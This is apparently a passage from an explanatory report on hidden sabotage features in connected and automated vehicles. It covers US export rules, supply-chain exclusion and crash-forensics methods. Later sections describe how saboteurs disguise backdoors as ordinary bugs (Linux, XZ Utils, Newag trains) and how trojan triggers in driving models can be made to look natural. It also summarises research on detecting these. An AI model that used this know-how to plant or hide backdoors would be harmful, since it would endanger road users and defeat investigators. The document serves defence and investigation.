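| Model year 2027 | Sales of connected cars by makers under such control, even if all the technology comes from elsewhere |
| January 1, 2029 | Importing their connectivity hardware, if it belongs to no model year |
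| Model year 2030 | Importing their connectivity hardware for cars |

Makers under Chinese or Russian control are also barred from offering commercial services with automated cars. The Bureau of Industry and Security's compliance guide gives robotaxis as an example. Fortune (2024) reported that Chinese-owned automated vehicles had driven 1.8 million miles in California since 2017. There was no evidence that the companies had misused them, but security experts said American authorities might not know if they had.

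### What counts as covered software

*Covered software* runs on the main processors of a vehicle's automated driving system or connectivity system. BIS understands an automated driving system as Level 3 or above. The connectivity system handles radio communication above 450 megahertz, such as mobile data, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. Covered software includes applications, operating systems and the software that links them. If a company under Chinese or Russian control supplied even one covered component of a driving system, BIS treats the whole package as coming from that company. BIS rejected setting a minimum percentage of such code because a supplier could evade it by adding harmless code.

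The rule leaves out several things that matter for hidden features:

- **Heavy vehicles.** The rule stops at 10,000 pounds, so it does not cover a city bus like Ruter's. BIS called the risks in commercial vehicles "grave" and promised a separate rule. The truckers' association OOIDA told Land Line that such a threat "should not be put on the back burner".
- **Battery management.** BIS first considered regulating six systems, including the one that manages the battery, but cut the list to two. In a car, the rule would therefore cover the mobile connection that Ruter found but not necessarily the battery controls behind it.
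- **Firmware.** This is software that directly operates a particular piece of hardware. BIS itself warns that someone in the supply chain could put a backdoor in firmware. Miller and Valasek reached the Jeep's brakes by replacing the firmware on one chip.
- **Older software.** The ban exempts components from before March 17, 2026, provided that no company under the control of a foreign adversary maintains or changes them after that date. BIS later said that old software loses the exemption if a foreign supplier delivers it after the date, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited FAQs on the Connected Vehicles Rule*.
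- **Open-source software.** The rule exempts it unless a company has changed it for its own products without sharing the result.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, welcomed the last exemption. BIS declined to restrict the exemption by where contributors live, because BIS relies on the openness of the code to reveal tampering. That is only partly reassuring, because the attacker who put a backdoor in XZ Utils left the script that activated it out of the public repository.

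It is unclear whether a Chinese company's open model weights would qualify as open-source software. eCFR's *ICTS Supply Chain* (2025) requires open-source software to have "human-readable source code" that is available "in its entirety". BIS added "in its entirety" partly because AI developers had begun to use "open-source" in new ways. But the rule does not mention weights, and no published legal analysis appears to settle the question. This matters because a backdoor in open weights can end up in every car built on them.

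### Declarations and authorisations

A maker whose cars contain permitted foreign software must send BIS a declaration of conformity at least 60 days before it first imports or sells each model year. A company officer or authorised employee certifies that the software did not come from a banned source. The maker must also keep records that identify the author, date, component and supplier of every proprietary addition. These records could help trace a saboteur of any nationality.

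The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) originally proposed that makers submit a full list of components, but the final rule only requires them to keep evidence and provide it on request. According to BIS guidance, a maker does not need a reply to its declaration before selling its cars. BIS can verify declarations but does not have to. A software update alone does not require a new declaration unless it makes the earlier one misleading about the software's source.

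BIS can also permit banned transactions. It publishes *general authorisations* for low-risk categories, and had issued three by the time the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reviewed the rule. A company that needs a *specific authorisation* must describe the software and explain how it would limit Chinese or Russian influence. BIS can then demand audits, component lists or controls on how the company is run. It doesn't publish its decisions on specific authorisations.

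Volvo Cars, which belongs to the Chinese group Geely, received a specific authorisation, according to Wheelfront. Polestar, which also belongs to Geely, was still in talks with the US authorities when News18a published *U.S. Restricts Chinese Software in Connected Vehicles; Automakers Seek Waivers*, and it lost its US authorisation in June 2026. Ownership alone therefore does not decide the outcome, but outsiders cannot easily identify the other factors. If BIS published the conditions without confidential details, other makers could learn which protections it considers adequate.

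It can also be difficult to decide which country a company belongs to. ECARX, a car technology supplier that wants to work with the American automated-driving company May Mobility, is based in London, incorporated in the Cayman Islands and listed on the Nasdaq. Yet "substantially all" of its operations and assets are in China, according to its annual report, as cited by The Wire China. The rule applies to control as well as headquarters, so it is harder to avoid by moving an office, but applying it takes more judgement.

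### Stricter proposals and other countries

The Connected Vehicle Security Act would put a tougher version of these bans into law. It left committee on July 22, 2026, but does not appear to have become law. As introduced in the U.S. Senate, the bill adds Iran and North Korea to the countries covered and, from January 1, 2027, would ban any connected vehicle made or designed in one of the four. It would also ban cars from manufacturers in which companies from those countries hold more than 15%. Each violation would cost at least $1.5 million or five times the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

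The bill would make authorisations harder to obtain, because the government would need "clear and convincing evidence" that an item posed no undue risk. The government would also have to publish a list of authorised items. Permissions already granted under the present rule could generally last until 2032.

The bill covers machine-learning models, but it keeps the present rule's exclusions at least until the government reviews them from 2030. It therefore does not clearly settle the question about open weights either.

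The EU's coordinated risk assessment of January 2026 identifies 107 risks, 14 of them as top risks, and comes with a toolbox of measures. Such a list can help governments set priorities without first deciding which country to exclude. But the number of risks does not show how likely an attack is, because analysts can list the same danger as one entry or ten.

China restricts foreign connected cars too. In 2021, it limited the use of Teslas at military sites and some government premises because of concerns about their cameras, and issued rules requiring companies to keep important vehicle data in the country. These measures mainly address spying and would do little against a feature that causes a car to crash, because the feature could work without sending data abroad.

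### Does exclusion by origin make sense?

A government can exclude a supplier without proving that the supplier's software contains a hidden feature. This is a serious advantage, because neither test driving nor backdoor detectors can rule one out. Exclusion also protects against harmful future updates. Even if inspectors could show that the current release had no hidden feature, the maker could add one in a later update, perhaps under orders from its government.

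Critics reply that the bans serve trade policy, and the wording of the Senate bill partly supports this view. Its findings begin with jobs, competitiveness and technological leadership, and present the number of cars that China exports as a problem. But a government can want to protect both its industry and its roads, so a mixed motive does not show that the danger is imaginary. Whatever the motive, the bans will probably reduce competition, because they shut out a large group of manufacturers and suppliers. They also affect American companies. General Motors intends to move production of one Buick model to Kansas in 2028, News18a reports.

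There is more evidence for the objection that origin is a poor guide to danger. Volkswagen is German, and Davis Lu sabotaged an employer in the United States. BIS cites SolarWinds as proof of what Russian intelligence can do, but SolarWinds is an American company, and the attackers got in from outside. A rule that excluded Russian suppliers would not have stopped them. BIS also does not treat software as Chinese or Russian merely because of an employee's citizenship. That is fairer to employees, but the rule therefore does not protect against insiders.

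The disagreement over exclusion depends on how much of the risk comes from the distrusted supplier. Suppose the yearly chance of a fleet-wide attack is 1% through that supplier, 1% through hackers and 0.5% through insiders at other companies, for a total of about 2.5%. If a replacement supplier carries a risk of 0.1%, exclusion lowers the total to about 1.6%, a reduction of roughly a third. If the distrusted supplier's risk is 5% instead, exclusion lowers the total from about 6.5% to 1.6%, a reduction of three quarters. These numbers are assumptions, and nobody has measured the real ones. The case for exclusion is strongest when a conflict with the supplier's government seems likely, because that government would then have a motive to attack many cars at once.

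### Alternatives to exclusion

| Measure | Can it stop a remote command from the maker? | Can it stop a harmful update? | Can it reveal a feature already installed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-code escrow | No | Only if someone checks every release | Only if someone reads and recognises it |
| Independent inspection | It can find the channel | Only if inspectors repeat it each time | Sometimes in code, less often in a model |
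| Locally controlled updates | Yes, if all traffic passes through the local system | It gives the operator time to examine or refuse it | No |
| Removal of connectivity | Yes | Yes, except during a workshop visit | No, though it blocks remote triggers |

In *source-code escrow*, the maker deposits its code with a third party, which releases it under agreed conditions, such as the maker's bankruptcy. This could let an operator keep its vehicles running after a supplier withdrew or a government cut the connection. Escrow offers little protection against sabotage unless somebody reads the code and uses a reproducible build to confirm that the vehicles run it. For a trained model, the deposit would also have to include the weights, training data and training code.

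Britain tried independent inspection with telecoms equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. From 2010, specialists at a centre in Banbury examined the company's products, and a board led by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) later oversaw their work. In 2019, the board said it could provide only limited assurance. The specialists had found serious defects and had struggled to confirm that the source code they read matched the software in use. The NCSC did not attribute the defects to the Chinese state. In 2020, after American sanctions had disrupted the company's chip supply, the government ordered mobile companies to remove Huawei's equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027.

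Inspection produced useful information about ordinary defects, which a ban would not have done. But it took years and did not settle whether Britain could rely on the equipment. An automated driving system would be harder to inspect because it has frequent releases and uses trained models.

A *locally controlled update server* deals with later releases more directly. The operator receives each update, tries it on one vehicle and decides whether to send it to the rest. It can also check that every vehicle gets the same file, which makes it harder for the maker to target a single bus. Ruter's delay is a simple version of this approach. But if the maker encrypts the update, the operator may learn little beyond its size and timing. A harmful function could also already be in the bus on delivery, and so need no update.

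The operator's control also has to be outside the maker's software. An approval button in Yutong's program would depend on Yutong to respect the operator's decision, whereas a firewall that Ruter owns would not. A second connection hidden elsewhere in the vehicle could still bypass the firewall, so the operator should check for one before relying on the firewall.

*Removing connectivity* is the simplest measure. Bus-News reports that Ruter can disconnect a bus by removing its SIM card. This prevents remote commands, but the bus then misses security fixes until a technician visits. Hidden features that don't need a remote trigger can also still work. The Senate bill would ban a Chinese connected car even if someone had disabled or removed the connection.

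For an ordinary bus with a driver and one external connection, a local firewall seems proportionate. It protects against hackers as well as the maker, and Ruter can keep the buses it already owns. A robotaxi is harder to isolate because it may need remote assistance and frequent updates, and delaying an update could leave a dangerous defect on the road. Its buyer would need either to trust the developer much more or to have the right and the expertise to examine every release.

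## After a crash, how can investigators tell sabotage from a defect?

After a driverless car crashes, most of the evidence is in the car's computers and on the maker's servers, so investigators depend on the maker even when it is a suspect. In the United States, the NTSB must give the FBI priority in the investigation if the attorney general determines that the crash may have been an intentional crime, such as sabotage.

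### Securing the records

Investigators first take the car offline, because an update or a few minutes of normal operation could overwrite its logs. They then copy its memory bit by bit and record a hash of the copy, so that anyone can later check that the copy is unchanged.

Most new American cars have an *event data recorder*, which stores speed, braking and accelerator position for about five seconds before a crash. A December 2024 rule extends this to 20 seconds in future models. The data can show that the car did not brake, but not why. Under US law they belong to the car's owner or lessee, so other people generally need consent or a court order to read them.

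UN Regulation 157 requires a separate log for automated lane keeping. It records when the system switched on or off, when it asked the driver to take over and when it began an emergency manoeuvre. Investigators must also be able to identify the software version present at each event. This log can show whether the person or the system was driving. Investigators also need the camera images, the list of detected objects and the planned path to find out whether the system detected a stop sign, and often only the manufacturer can read those data.

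A crash in Key Largo, Florida, shows how hard it can be to get the crash data. In April 2019, a Tesla using Autopilot drove past a stop sign at a T-junction, hit a parked car and killed Naibel Benavides Leon. Tesla told her family's lawyers that it did not have the detailed crash data. An expert they hired recovered the data from the car's computer and found that the car had sent a copy to Tesla within minutes of the crash, then deleted its own copy. Tesla called its earlier answer a mistake. In August 2025, a jury found the company one-third responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million.

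An attacker who controls the computer that writes a vehicle's logs can falsify them. Investigators therefore compare the logs with records the attacker probably could not reach, such as street-camera recordings and mobile network data.

### Identifying the software

Investigators next need to establish which programs and model weights were running and compare them with the approved build. The maker holds the build, and in countries with type approval it must also keep records of the approved versions. A version number is weak evidence of a match because someone can alter a file without changing the number, whereas a hash of the file is much harder to fake.

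If the hashes differ, investigators have to look at what changed. A failing memory chip flips scattered bits, which are very unlikely to form a working instruction to ignore stop signs. A workshop may also have installed the wrong software release by mistake.

If the hashes match, nobody altered the stored files after approval. But a match cannot rule out tampering before approval, because the approved build would contain the same changes. It also cannot rule out an attack that changed only the computer's working memory and vanished when the power went off. If the maker hands over the source code, a reproducible build can show whether the approved program came from it.

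### Reproducing the failure

Investigators can then replay the recorded camera, lidar and radar data through the same software on a test bench. If the recorded pictures are clear and the software misses the sign again, a loose cable was not the cause. If it detects the sign, the failure may have depended on something missing from the replay, such as the date, the car's position or a message from outside. It may also have been a momentary hardware fault. Investigators can restore the missing inputs one at a time and run an older release on the same data for comparison.

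Investigators who reproduce the failure in a replay learn which conditions produced it, but not whether anybody chose those conditions. If the trigger was a secret message that the car did not log, they may never be able to reproduce the failure in the lab.

### Looking for a purpose

A strange condition can have an innocent explanation. In 2015, the US aviation regulator warned that a Boeing 787 could lose all its AC electrical power after 248 days of continuous operation. A 248-day timer sounds like sabotage, but a counter of hundredths of a second that can hold values up to 2³¹ overflows after that long:

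2³¹ / (100 × 86,400 seconds per day) ≈ 248.6 days

Investigators should be more suspicious of a trigger condition that has no engineering explanation and benefits somebody. Davis Lu's code at Eaton, for example, activated when the company disabled his account. But a motive shows only who might have wanted the function.

Development records can show who added the suspect code. They list which account changed each line, when, in response to which requirement, and who approved the change. Makers and suppliers hold these records, so investigators may need a court order or a police search to get them. The account may not identify the person responsible, since a saboteur can use a colleague's password. Messages, such as the 2006 email at Volkswagen, are usually better evidence of intent. Finding no such messages proves little, because employees may have deleted them.

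### The Newag trains

In 2022, several Impuls trains from the Polish manufacturer Newag would not start after SPS, an independent workshop company, had taken them in for servicing. RailTarget reports that SPS planned to tow one away with a working Impuls, but that train also stopped once staff had coupled the two. Another train failed in similar circumstances at a workshop in Szczecin. With more than half of the trains out of service, the Lower Silesian railway had to change its timetable. Newag said that a "safety system" had blocked them, but there was no mention of one in the 20,000 pages of documentation. SPS faced penalties of several thousand złoty a day and hired Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers.

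The group compared the code of working trains with that of stopped ones, according to Gizmodo's *How a group of train hackers exposed a right to repair nightmare*. In a conference talk, Redford, q3k and MrTick, in *We've not been trained for this*, three of its members, said they had found code that simulated failures when it detected attempts at servicing. *They're putting DRM in trains, now*, an article in PC Gamer, describes several of the triggers:

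- A timer blocked a train that had stood still for too long. The manufacturer later lengthened the period to 21 days.
- A location check blocked trains that stayed in certain places, mostly workshops of Newag's competitors. One belonged to SPS.
- One train had a date check for November 21, 2021, when it was due for servicing.

The date check seems to have contained an ordinary bug. According to Dragon Sector, it compared the day, month and year separately, requiring a day of at least 21, a month of at least 11 and a year of at least 2021, so it could act only in the last days of November and December. The group also reported that an undocumented sequence of button presses in the cab released a blocked train.

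An idle timer alone might have been a badly designed safety feature, but the coordinates of rival workshops are much harder to explain as a mistake. Newag also had a financial motive. Redford and colleagues recount that train operators said they had paid it more than €20,000 to unlock a single train, a job that took Newag ten minutes.

Newag said its software was "clean" and that it had never added anything to cause deliberate failures, according to wPolityce's *Chcą odebrać immunitet Matysiak!*. It also commissioned an audit from an expert at a scientific institution. According to wPolityce's *Newag vs. Matysiak. Gigant zabrał głos ws. immunitetu posłanki*, the company says the audit did not confirm that the mechanisms existed and refuted the hackers' "hypotheses". The audit would be strong evidence only if the expert examined copies taken from the stopped trains before anyone could replace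 the software, and if other specialists could repeat the work.

Newag has also said that it reported suspected unauthorised changes to the trains' control systems before the story became public. An outsider could in principle have added the locks, but Woźniak's *Newag admits* reports that the company admitted in the copyright case that Dragon Sector had not modified the software. Any other outsider would have needed access to several trains and a reason to send repair work to Newag.

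Much of the legal dispute is about whether Dragon Sector was allowed to examine the software. Newag's *Biala ksiega chronologia* (2025) argues that only an authorised holder of software may decompile it (turn the program back into readable code), and that Dragon Sector, SPS and the Lower Silesian railway all lacked a licence for the control system. According to Gizmodo, Dragon Sector replied that an authorised workshop had hired it and that it had never heard of such licences. In 2021, the EU's highest court ruled in another case that a lawful purchaser may decompile a program to correct errors. If Newag won on this point, owners elsewhere might need a manufacturer's permission to investigate its software.

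By 2026, Newag was suing SPS and members of Dragon Sector in two courts. The Spider's Web article *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (2026) reports that Newag is seeking over 6.4 million złoty in Warsaw for copyright infringement and unfair competition, and over 5.1 million in Gdańsk, mainly for damage to its reputation. Krechetov and Savenkova's *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* reports that when the Warsaw case began, SPS was preparing a counterclaim for an apology and the cost of the idle trains.

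Newag also tried to sue Paulina Matysiak, a member of parliament who had raised the matter there. A court in Tarnów rejected the claim because of her immunity, and the company asked parliament to lift it. Poland's competition authority has opened an inquiry, and a criminal investigation was still under way around May 2026. No Newag employee had been formally accused, according to Do Rzeczy's *Polska firma chce odebrania immunitetu poseł Matysiak*.

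The published findings are strong evidence that somebody put the locks in deliberately, but they do not show who wrote or ordered them. Newag's development records might show this, though none appear to be public.

### The Porsches that would not start

A mass failure of Porsches in Russia is much harder to interpret. In late November 2025, hundreds of owners reported that their cars had cut out or would not start. The dealer group Rolf blamed a lost connection to the factory-fitted satellite alarm, which can immobilise a car. A representative said the failure might be deliberate but offered no evidence. Porsche had stopped deliveries to Russia in 2022, which encouraged speculation about a remote shutdown.

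Mechanics got some cars running by resetting or disconnecting the alarm unit. That supports Rolf's account of which part stopped the cars, but it isn't evidence of sabotage. Signal jamming, a server fault or an expired service could also have broken the connection, and an alarm designed to immobilise a car when it loses contact would do so in each case. Investigators would need the server records and the alarm's code to distinguish these causes, and nobody appears to have published an independent analysis of either.

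### How much should a suspicious finding count?

Suppose an investigator assumes that 1 in 1,000 crashes like this one is due to sabotage, which gives starting odds of 1 to 999. She then finds that the cars ignore stop signs in only one district, and judges this finding 50 times likelier under sabotage than under a defect. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 50:

odds of sabotage = 1/999 × 50 = 50/999

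probability of sabotage = 50 / (50 + 999) ≈ 5%

The finding makes sabotage far more likely than before, but a defect is still about 20 times as likely as sabotage. A second, independent finding of the same strength would raise the probability of sabotage to about 71%. If one wrong value in a district's settings explains both the missed signs and their location, though, the findings are not independent, and the investigator should not count them twice.

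Some findings are much stronger evidence. If a rival's coordinates were 100,000 times more likely to be in the code with sabotage than with a defect, finding them would by itself raise the probability of sabotage to 99%. All these numbers are assumptions, and the starting odds are especially uncertain because no confirmed sabotage of driving software is publicly known.

### Bugs that look accidental

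A saboteur can reduce the strength of the evidence by imitating a common mistake. In 2003, somebody broke into a server that held a copy of the Linux operating system's source code and added a check containing this expression:

current->uid = 0

In the C programming language, one equals sign sets a value and two compare values. The line had one where a comparison needs two, so it made the user the administrator, whose number is 0, instead of checking whether they already were. Developers noticed because the change did not appear in the main copy of the code. If the same line had come from a trusted colleague through the normal process, they might well have taken it for a typing error.

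The attacker behind the XZ Utils backdoor also left a stray full stop in a small test program, which kept it from compiling. As a result, the build tool left out a security feature called Landlock, as it would on a computer that didn't support it. Anyone could make that mistake, but it looks deliberate mainly because investigators know what else the attacker did.

If honest programmers make a particular mistake as often as saboteurs imitate it, finding it makes sabotage neither more nor less likely. Investigators then have to examine its author's behaviour, such as whether the person opposed a repair, weakened a test that would have caught the fault, or made several small changes that are harmful only together. In 2023, months before the backdoor appeared, the XZ attacker persuaded Google to run the tests in its public bug-testing service without a function that the backdoor later used.

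Even a good investigation may end without an answer if the saboteur made one plausible mistake and told nobody.

### Triggers that nobody planted

A trained model can contain triggers that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues call these "natural" trojans and trace them to shortcuts that the model learns from its training data. If most pictures of cows show grass, the model may rely on the grass to recognize cows. A driving model might learn to miss stop signs in front of yellow walls because its training pictures showed no stop signs there. An attacker who discovers such a shortcut can exploit it like a planted backdoor.

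TrojAI's testers looked for candidate weaknesses of this kind and then probed them by adding patches to pictures. Other researchers have found that such weaknesses are common. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reported 315 natural backdoors in 56 ordinary models from the internet. Existing scanners, designed for planted backdoors, found at most 65 of them.

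In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) tried to separate natural triggers from planted ones. Their method finds the features that normally distinguish two classes, then checks whether the trigger consists of the same features. If a patch showing a large "30" makes a model mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign, the trigger is probably natural, because numbers distinguish the two signs. A yellow sticker that causes the same mistake is more suspicious, because neither sign normally has one.

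On models from TrojAI and elsewhere, the method removed 78% to 100% of one scanner's false alarms but increased missed backdoors by up to 30%. An attacker could also make a trigger look natural by choosing one that resembles a real sign. A flag from a detector, even one that scored well in TrojAI's tests, therefore shows that a trigger may exist but not that someone planted it.

The training records can help more. If investigators find a group of altered pictures, they can retrain the model without them and see whether the trigger stops working. If it does, the pictures were probably the cause. If the trigger still works in models trained from scratch on clean data, it probably arose naturally. But a wrong label can be an accident, so investigators must also find out who supplied the pictures and whether that person made the same mistake elsewhere. They won't be able to learn from any development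 record why the network learned a particular shortcut.

### Fingerprints of an attack

Logs of how a car behaved might at least narrow down the kind of attack. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) tested five categories of attack on two small research cars that followed a road with one camera. Each run lasted 13 seconds, with the attack in the last eight. They recorded steering, processing time and frame rate (pictures processed per second), and report that different attacks left consistent and separable patterns. The experiment covered only attacks, so the last column of the table adds ordinary faults that could plausibly leave similar traces.

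| Attack | Steering | Processing | Ordinary fault that might look similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small change to the camera picture, calculated once (FGSM) | Moderate deviation | Almost normal | Glare or a dirty lens |
| Small change, recalculated repeatedly (PGD) | Large deviation, often with rapid swings | Much slower | A badly written update that overloads the computer |
| False steering commands | Steady pull to one side | Almost normal | A wrongly calibrated steering sensor |
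| Delayed or dropped pictures | Often little deviation | Much slower, with a low frame rate | An overheating computer |
| False lane lines from a projector | Large deviation | Almost normal | Old lane markings left after roadworks |

These fingerprints may help investigators decide where to look. If the steering commands differ from the model's output, for example, they should examine the connection between the two. But telling five attacks apart is a different task from telling an attack from a fault.

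The cars also drove in easy conditions, at only 1 to 2 metres per second, with controlled lighting and clear lane markings. In most of the attacks, the attacker already had access to the system and knew the model completely. A full-size car combines several sensors, which could hide or change the patterns. An attacker who knew that investigators used fingerprints might also make the attack look like an overheating computer.

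Traces of an attack do not prove that it caused the crash either. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks that made a detector fail more than 70% of the time had no effect on the complete driving system. Investigators would need to replay the drive without the attack to see whether the car still crashes.

### What depends on the answer in law

American law requires a maker to recall cars with a safety-related defect, even if nobody has been hurt. It does not require proof that the fault was accidental, so a hidden feature that made cars ignore stop signs would almost certainly count as a defect. It is less clear whether a security vulnerability would, because it causes no harm until someone exploits it. When Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after the Jeep attack, it said it had found no defect and was acting out of caution.

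In a draft enforcement bulletin of April 2016, NHTSA said that a vulnerability can be a safety defect. It proposed to consider how long people had known about the flaw, and what expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment an attacker would need. These factors closely resemble those in the points system of ISO/SAE 21434. The draft set no score at which a maker must order a recall, so companies and the agency can still disagree about whether a flaw that is hard to exploit requires one.

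In the European Union, the distinction between sabotage and defect will matter less to an injured person. The new product liability law, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, treats software as a product and holds manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of negligence. Courts must consider safety-related cybersecurity requirements when deciding whether a product is defective. The directive covers products that go on the market after December 9, 2026, and the old rules still apply to earlier ones.

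If a hacker exploits a defect, the maker's liability to the victim stays the same, although the maker can try to recover the money from the hacker. The victim must still show that the car was defective. A court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if the maker refuses. These powers would help in a case like the one in Key Largo. A maker whose car met every reasonable expectation of security could still escape liability for an exceptional attack.

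Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay first when an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can refuse or reduce payment for the policyholder's own injuries if they result from a software change that the policy prohibits and that he made or knew about, or from his failure to install an update that he knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. Other victims still get paid, and the insurer can claim the money back from the person who broke the rule. An owner who removed a speed limiter could therefore have to pay for all the damage, but he would keep his cover if a hacker had altered the car without his knowledge.
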